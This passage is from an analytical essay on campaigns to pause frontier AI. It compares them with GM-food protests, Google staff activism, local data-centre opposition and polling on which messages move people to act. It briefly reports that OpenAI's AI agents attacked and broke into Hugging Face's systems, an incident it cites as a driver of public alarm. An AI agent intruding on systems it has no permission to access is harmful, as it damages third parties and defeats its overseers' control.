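| Ownership | Three companies with about half the seed market | A handful of companies, with two American ones in front |
| Who could refuse the product | Supermarkets with a cheap substitute | Businesses and individuals, many of whom find it useful |
| Trigger events | Mad cow disease, Dolly the sheep | AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a researcher's resignation |
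| State interest | Moderate, mostly commercial | Strong, both economic and military |
| International rivalry | A trade dispute with the United States | Competition between the United States and China |
| Where campaigners could win | Shops, national governments and EU votes | Mainly company boards, Washington and Beijing |

The European campaign against GM food won over the shops between Monsanto and the public, which could drop GM ingredients and carry on as before. It never persuaded Monsanto itself to stop. Ownership in AI is concentrated, so campaigners have only a few companies to persuade, which looks like an advantage. But these companies sell directly to their users, and a boycott would have to ask those users to give up a product they like. Its aim would be to stop the training of new models, which users don't see and which could be paused without taking away the product they already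 have.

The comparison between genetically modified crops and AI is weaker still because governments have more at stake in AI. The United States, Canada and Argentina went to the World Trade Organization over Europe's delays in approving the crops and won in 2006, but by then the delays had lasted for years, and a government can tolerate losing a trade case over a popular policy. A government that thinks AI will decide which country is strongest will resist restrictions much harder.

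The most serious difference between the campaigns against GM food and AI is geographic. Europeans who didn't want to eat GM food could avoid it even though American farmers planted millions of hectares of GM crops. People who fear extinction from AI gain little from a European ban if American or Chinese companies build the dangerous system anyway. A ban in one country or region would help mainly if others adopted it too, or if the place that adopted it controlled something the others needed, such as advanced chips.

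Harrison argues that rivalry between states does not make restraint impossible. In Kazakhstan, then part of the Soviet Union, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, and the test site closed two years later. But the Soviet state was falling apart, and it already had thousands of warheads, so it gave up much less by cancelling tests than a state would by falling behind in a race.

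### A cancellation that protest probably did not cause

Protesters can be wrong to take credit when a project ends soon after they protest against it, as the British geoengineering experiment SPICE shows. In September 2011 its scientists announced that they would pump water up a long hose to a balloon. They wanted to test equipment that might one day spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth.

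On 26 September they postponed the test to allow more discussion. The same day, the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, published an open letter opposing the test. More than 50 organisations eventually signed it. The team cancelled the test the following April.

Harrison reports that the lead scientist, Matthew Watson, instead attributed the cancellation to a conflict of interest, because some of the engineers had applied for a patent on a similar balloon. Protest may still have contributed, since the team had expected opposition when it postponed the test. Harrison estimates protest's contribution at 10 to 30 percentage points. The estimate is 30 to 60 points for a Harvard experiment that an advisory committee halted in 2021, weeks after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council objected. Both were small university projects with no product to sell, so even the Harvard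 case is weak evidence of how an AI company would respond.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

Staff can pressure an AI company in ways outsiders can't, because the company needs them. In March 2018 news reports revealed that Google was helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and some resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

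Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes such successes to bargaining power, or how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree. Specialists were scarce, and even those with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis himself had said that researchers should "vote with their feet" and that each had a lot of power.

A rough calculation shows why Google gave way. If replacing a specialist cost $400,000, losing 1 in 100 of the 3,000 signers would have cost Google $12 million. The Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, although executives hoped it would lead to much more military work. Google could also drop it without changing its main business.

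Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work, so the protest had more effect on who built the system than on whether it was built. Google's restraint did not last. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and in February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons from its principles. The announcement, co-written by Hassabis, cited global competition for leadership in AI.

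By then, staff had lost a second fight, over Project Nimbus, a contract Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Employees protested for years, and in April 2024 Google fired about 50 of them after sit-ins at its offices. Pi and colleagues say that the contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services, so conceding would have been far more expensive than letting the Maven contract run out.

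The Maven case suggests that staff can win a narrow demand that costs their employer little, but a pause on frontier development is a much larger demand. Amodei has warned that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which may reduce staff bargaining power. If it does, employees willing to refuse work have a reason to do so soon.

### Has any company promised a conditional pause?

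In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to pause training the most powerful systems for six months, but none did. The demand that Trazzi took to Google DeepMind in September 2025, and later to the other companies, was easier to accept because a company would have to stop only if its rivals did.

Hassabis came closest to accepting a pause. When an interviewer asked in January 2026 whether he would support one if everyone else joined, he answered "I think so". This was a personal opinion that did not commit Google to anything or lead to a written policy. He also did not say how anyone would check that the others had stopped.

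A much bigger shift came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, though he launched his own AI company a few months later.

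They endorsed pacing AI development rather than pausing it. Amodei said pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders check the results. He also wanted the leading companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the speed of progress, which he said would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Agreements with authoritarian governments would follow, as far as possible.

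Anthropic immediately made one concrete promise, to let independent evaluators work inside the company with offices, access badges and laptops, and OpenAI said it would do the same (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). This could eventually make a conditional pause more practical, because evaluators with daily access would be well placed to tell whether a rival had really stopped.

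In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing in general. By early December 2026, no major company appeared to have publicly promised to stop developing stronger models if all the others stopped too.

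There are good reasons to doubt that protest caused even the partial shift. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Berkowitz adds public alarm, the unpopularity of data centres and November's approaching midterm elections, but mentions no protest group. TheWrap also points to a commercial motive, since a company that sells itself on safety had to say something before selling shares to the public.

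Executives would have little reason to credit protesters even if the protests had influenced them, so their silence doesn't show whether they were influenced. The clearest human influence came from inside the companies. The title of Amodei's essay echoes that of the July staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and the essay came days after Coxon's resignation. This looks more like the staff campaign against Project Maven at Google than like pressure from street protests, although marches may have made it slightly easier for staff to speak up.

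Some technology leaders objected to the idea that companies could not ensure safety on their own, according to Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, it would show they were only seeking favourable regulation or playing election politics. His suspicion may be unfair, but the test is reasonable, because a company can endorse a slowdown without giving anything up as long as someone else has to act first.

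Governments gave them little help. President Trump dismissed the warnings and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. A conditional pause that includes Chinese developers therefore can't begin until the American and Chinese governments, which distrust each other, agree to it, however many American companies promise to pause.

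### Why neighbours can stop a data centre

Opponents of data centres have stopped projects, while the marchers have not yet stopped a training run. Pi and colleagues cite successful local campaigns in Indiana and Missouri. In Peculiar, a small Missouri town, the developer's confidentiality agreements prevented elected officials from telling residents about the plans. Residents organised anyway, and in October 2024 the town removed data centres from the land uses its zoning rules allowed. In September 2025 Google withdrew a plan for a large site in Indianapolis shortly before the city council was due to vote.

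Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of American data center projects blocked and $46 billion delayed in the two years to March 2025.

Local campaigns against data centres have most of the advantages that a campaign against AI risk lacks. Neighbours can point to noise, water use and electricity bills. The developer needs planning permission for a particular piece of land, and the councillors who grant it may lose their seats over a few hundred votes. A council that refuses permission loses some tax revenue but doesn't have to give up AI.

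No one needs a town's permission to train a model. A company can do it in existing data centres, often in several places at once, and nearby residents would have no way of knowing. A town's veto also covers only its own land. If a developer can choose among 20 suitable towns, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

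Towns copy each other, so the chance of a wider refusal is higher than that. Delays also add to companies' costs, and if enough places refused, computing power would grow more slowly. That would slow frontier AI somewhat, even if the residents had never thought about extinction. But most residents want a quieter building, a lower electricity bill or a site somewhere else. A developer can often offer one of those, and campaigners for a pause can't count on the residents' support after that.

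### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several bills on advanced AI in 2026, but none had become law by early December. The one closest to the protesters' demands is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in February, which connects the bill to people close to the protest movement, but more to their arguments than to any march. He was also a long-standing critic of large technology companies, so his criticism did not depend on protests outside OpenAI.

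News reports give other causes for the wider rush to legislate. TheWrap says that warnings from departing AI company employees prompted lawmakers to act. Berkowitz reports that, 51 days before the midterms, legislators realised they could win votes by cracking down on AI, and that some begged Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session. Protesters hope to create this kind of pressure, but nobody has shown that they did.

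Protesters may have had a smaller influence that news reports would miss. PauseAI US takes its supporters to meet members of Congress, and a politician who has already heard the case for a pause may respond faster when a crisis comes. The campaign against GM crops worked roughly this way. Its organisers had spent years on the subject before mad cow disease made people listen. But Europe's campaigners needed only five of fifteen governments to block new approvals. An American law to pause AI would need majorities in both houses and President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto.

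## Who joins, and which message moves people to act

American voters want stricter rules on AI than Congress has passed. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. Asked to choose between mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models and no regulation, 78 per cent chose the standards and 8 per cent chose no regulation. Democrats and Republicans were two to six points apart on the main questions. In Britain, the 2026 survey *UK Compass* found that 85 per cent of people want stronger laws to make AI safe.

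If Londoners think like the rest of the country, about 6 million adults in the city want stronger AI laws. The biggest AI march there drew at most 1,000 people, or about one for every 6,000 of those adults.

Most people who sympathise with a movement don't join its protests. In 1983 more than half a million people demonstrated in The Hague against nuclear missiles, and the sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied how residents of one Dutch community responded. About three-quarters sympathised with the cause, but only about one in ten intended to go and roughly 4 per cent went. Winning over everyone who disagreed would have raised attendance to about 5 per cent, assuming the converts behaved like existing sympathisers. If everyone who intended to go had gone, it would have risen to about 10 per cent.

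This suggests that AI campaigners need to recruit people and raise the issue's salience more than they need to change minds. That is true for regulation but less so for a pause. Offered a choice between mandatory standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred standards by 66 to 21 per cent. They preferred a temporary ban, by 63 to 17, only when the alternative was no rules. In the same poll, 82 per cent agreed that a company should have to show it can control AI smarter than people before building any, which is close to what PauseAI wants. But people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, so the forced choice is probably a better guide to how they would react if a politician offered something milder than a pause.

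AI was a low priority for the public in 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that June of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The alarming incidents of 2026 may have changed that.

PauseAI UK expects people to become worried about AI mainly because AI improves. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller assumes that the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve, so more people become worried as AI advances. If the evidence grew by one standard deviation a year, starting three standard deviations short of what the average person needs, the worried share would go from 0.1 per cent to 2.3, then 16, then 50. That is roughly a seventeenfold rise, then sevenfold, then threefold, so the growth rate falls well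 before everyone is convinced. The model also covers only worry, which the Dutch figures show can be a poor predictor of attendance.

### Two tests of the message

In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran the most thorough test so far. The lab registered its analysis plan in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the index to the most effective message, so the 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers were willing to act.

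Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that are happening now and on harms to others they care about. What people read was assigned at random, but their anger was not, so anger may predict action partly because people who are inclined to protest get angry more easily.

The lab planned eight groups of participants in its Manifund funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If it kept to that plan and the groups were equal, each had about 430 people, enough to reliably detect a difference between two harms of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more. The order of harms in the middle of the index is therefore less certain than the gap between the top and bottom.

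Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth.

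| | Social Change Lab, Britain | Trippenbach and colleagues, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Read about a harm, then report willingness to act | Pick the most and least compelling of four messages, 15 times |
| Strongest theme | Environmental damage | Jobs |
| Jobs | 58 on an index topped by 100 | First of six |
| Extinction | Last | Last |
| Not tested | | Environmental damage |

The American method can rank the 18 messages but can't show whether any of them works. One would come first and another last whether all of them moved people to protest or none did.

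Trippenbach and colleagues think the extinction message did poorly because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Fear of nuclear war is the obvious counterexample, since it brought 4 per cent of the Dutch population out to protest in one day. The researchers answer that people in the early 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. This is a fair reply, although many of the marchers in The Hague were too young to remember any war. If the reply is right, the incidents of 2026 should have made AI catastrophe easier to imagine than it was at the time of their test.

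### What stated willingness predicts

People's intentions predict their behaviour, but not very well. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. In the Dutch study, about six in ten of those who meant to march did not go.

Trippenbach and colleagues found a reason to doubt that their winning message, about jobs, would move people to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw politics as the answer, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore win every comparison in a survey and still lead more people to retrain than to protest.

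Social Change Lab offered participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed it. Signing is real behaviour, but it took seconds and the participants were already at a screen. The overall figure also doesn't show that one harm produced more signatures than another. In its funding application, the lab said one of the project's main risks was that messages that work in a controlled setting might fail outside it.

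A message that changes opinions may not be the one that gets people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot persuasion on 14,779 people across various causes. The chatbots raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but their effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behaviour. Similarly, Transformer reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but environmental damage was the most effective at making people willing to act.

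Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, worked with Extinction Rebellion to test its recruitment messages on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. PauseAI UK could run a similar test by randomly varying its adverts and counting how many people each one brings to the next march.

### When extinction did recruit

The closest thing to field evidence on AI contradicts the message tests. Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *Pull the plug*, Formosa Deportiva's reprint of a *Guardian* report. They reached 681 in the week Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". No AI news about jobs or relationships is known to have brought the group a comparable rise in sign-ups.

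Both findings can be right, because movements recruit unusual people, whose responses barely affect a survey's average. In an invented example, a million people hear a message about jobs, and 50,000 (5 per cent) sign a petition but only 100 (1 in 10,000) volunteer. Another million hear about extinction, and 10,000 (1 per cent) sign but 500 (1 in 2,000) volunteer. Neither experiment would have detected a difference like this in volunteering, because a sample of a few thousand contains almost nobody committed enough to volunteer.

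The surge is also weak evidence about which wording moves people to act. Coxon was an insider who had just given up his job, and the story was widely reported. People frightened of extinction would naturally look for PauseAI, while those angry about data centres had other groups to join. The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old conservation charity, grew from 400 to 4,000 as developers planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland.

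Even a successful extinction warning drew far more sign-ups than offers to volunteer. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British chapter in the days after the September warnings. If that means at least 20,000, then the 681 people who offered to volunteer across all 17 PauseAI countries equal at most about 3 for every 100 British sign-ups. The two counts may not cover the same days.

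Argument can raise people's estimates of the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent after a talk at Harvard. Estimates changed most among those who had known least about the subject. But people who choose to attend such a talk, and whose median estimate is already 50 per cent, are hardly typical, and the survey measured only their beliefs, not whether they acted on them.

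Polls don't always predict who joins. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73 per cent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35, but Pull the Plug's 300 or so members are mostly between 20 and 40. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender called Emma, joined after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's warning. She had never taken direct action before she helped disrupt a dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. Miller, handing out leaflets outside a London Underground station, heard about "killing everyone" more from young people, while others worried about schoolchildren's thinking and sloppy office work. That fits the extinction message's slightly better result among the youngest Americans.

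Strong belief in AI risk isn't enough to make people act. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates in San Francisco feel and their openness to drastic action.

The sociologist Doug McAdam found a similar pattern among students accepted for Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign to register black voters in Mississippi in 1964. He compared 720 who went with 239 who withdrew. Both groups believed strongly in the cause, but those who went belonged to more organisations and were more likely to have close friends who were going too.

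### A coalition or a single issue

If the message tests are right, the easiest way to draw a large crowd is to invite people who worry about more immediate harms. Organisers of the London march in February 2026 did this. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, told the marchers that they disagreed on many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Transformer's reporter met illustrators who said AI was stealing their work and a musician who wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI. Many people brought up data centres and water. One speaker, who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI.

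Leicht, who fears that protest would discredit experts, also thinks the founders of such a movement would lose control of it. He says arguments about losing control of AI have not caught on despite plenty of publicity, so organisers would have to draw on anger about jobs, inequality or big technology companies. Those grievances suit a popular campaign better than extinction does, and he expects them to become the movement's main focus, especially since the 2028 American election is likely to be populist.

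He also thinks the movement's demands would go out of date. Members commit to specific demands and tend to treat a change as betrayal, but nobody yet knows which policies will make AI safe, and the useful ones change with the technology. He cites a pause at the level of GPT-4 and limits on training runs at around 10²⁵ operations as demands that were already unworkable by 2025. Stop AI's proposal contains versions of both.

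Members also could not easily tell whether they were winning. A road safety campaign can move from seat belts to speed limits and still judge its progress by counting deaths, but a campaign against extinction risk has no such measure. Politicians could therefore satisfy a crowd that wants "AI regulation" with laws that do nothing to prevent catastrophe.

Partisanship is a related danger. Leicht credits conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn with defeating the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025. The groups that have backed AI marches since then are mostly on the left. Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the Good Law Project, Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK among the backers of December's march. The small gap between American parties could widen quickly if Republican voters came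 to see AI safety as their opponents' cause.

Social Change Lab, where Cathy Rogers is a senior researcher, argued in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that grievances are the first of five ingredients a movement needs, and that those about AI were still scattered and local. It said AI campaigners had not joined them into one global demand, as the climate movement had done with its concerns. The article credits the wrongful arrest of a man named Williams with forcing cities such as San Francisco to ban facial recognition, but San Francisco's ban came in 2019, before the arrest in 2020. The main point still holds, because anger over separate harms won't create pressure for a common policy unless somebody connects them.

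PauseAI UK tries to march with other groups without merging with them. It kept its own demands and sign-up page for the February march, where it and Pull the Plug brought roughly equal numbers of people. Miller writes that having the main demand in the group's name guards against distortion, and that the group stays out of party politics by sticking to one issue. He treats concern about job losses and autonomous weapons as a step towards worrying about extinction. PauseAI US also has its main demand in its name, and for further protection it vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging.

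This is a good answer to the fear of capture, and events so far support it. By the end of the year each British group was leading its own march. In November, three PauseAI UK marchers, aged 24, 33 and 60, talked about extinction in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Two weeks later, a bookkeeper on Pull the Plug's march told ETV Bharat about jobs, farmland and wealth "concentrated at the top". Reporters choose whom to quote, but neither group seems to have taken over the other.

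The demand for a pause is a weaker answer to the problem of outdated demands. "Pause" contains no technical threshold, so it should go out of date more slowly than Stop AI's numbers. But a group named after its policy would find it very hard to drop that policy if another turned out to be safer. Leicht uses the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union to show that a mixed crowd united by one demand can't easily be moved on to another. That campaign also got the one thing it asked for, which can be read as evidence against him. Leicht thinks AI safety has no demand that large, but a global pause surely is one.

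Some people who work on AI risk object to coalitions for a different reason. They think the policies that would help, such as an agreement with China to stop frontier development, are so drastic that politicians will adopt them only if they understand what superintelligence would mean. Allies who want cheaper electricity don't help politicians understand that. On this view, a coalition is useful for passing a modest, already drafted law, such as one on developers' liability, but much less useful for winning a pause.

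Leicht instead proposes narrow groups that each speak for real constituents. He praises Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Such groups are hard to capture because their aims are so limited, but for the same reason none of them is likely to ask for a pause.

Campaigners may not have to choose a single message. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found, in experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends a sequence of messages that Engagious found worked with men and women on both the left and the right. The sequence starts with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves to the Hugging Face attack, and only then raises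 catastrophe and the regulations that might prevent it. Miller's stepping stones follow the same order. Nobody has yet shown that people who join over present problems later take up the issue of catastrophe.

### Whether marchers come back

A coalition that draws a large crowd once may not be able to sustain a campaign. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci describes this problem in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington had to arrange buses, food and loudspeakers for a quarter of a million people, and could do it because activists had spent years building organisations. Politicians could therefore judge from the size of the crowd how much else the movement could do. Online tools now let people gather a similar crowd in days, without building organisations first. Tufekci argues that such movements often get stuck after their first big success, in what she calls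 a tactical freeze, because they have no accepted way to make decisions, negotiate or change tactics.

Among AI protests, her warning best fits the October 2026 walkout. The group that organised it was two months old, though its ties to established unions may make up for its youth. PauseAI has closer to the reverse problem. It has spent three years on training weekends, local groups and a website that gives volunteers tasks, but its marches are still small.

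Attending one protest can lead people to attend another, at least under some conditions. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2021) ran a field experiment at a university in Hong Kong before the city's annual pro-democracy march in July 2017. They offered to pay randomly chosen students to help count the crowd, which meant going to the march, and varied how many students in each course and year received the offer. Students who received it were more likely to attend the following year's march, without pay, but only if enough of their classmates had received the offer too.

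The Hong Kong experiment is much stronger evidence than McAdam's finding that Freedom Summer volunteers stayed more active in politics for decades than those who withdrew, because chance decided who received the offer. Both studies suggest that friends are important. For AI campaigners, the Hong Kong result suggests that ten people from one university department are more valuable recruits than ten strangers who each saw an advert. PauseAI UK tends to hold a conference just before a protest and get local groups to arrange transport together, which probably helps for this reason. However, the Hong Kong students were joining a large movement that many of their friends already supported.

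In an earlier experiment at the same university, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students before the 2016 march how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to go, apparently because they felt less needed. Granovetter's model of protest assumes the opposite, that people become more likely to join as more others do. The plan for a march in Washington that will go ahead only once 100,000 people have pledged to come relies on the same assumption. High expected turnout may not be a problem for a small movement yet, since people who hear that 300 are expected will still think one more makes a difference.
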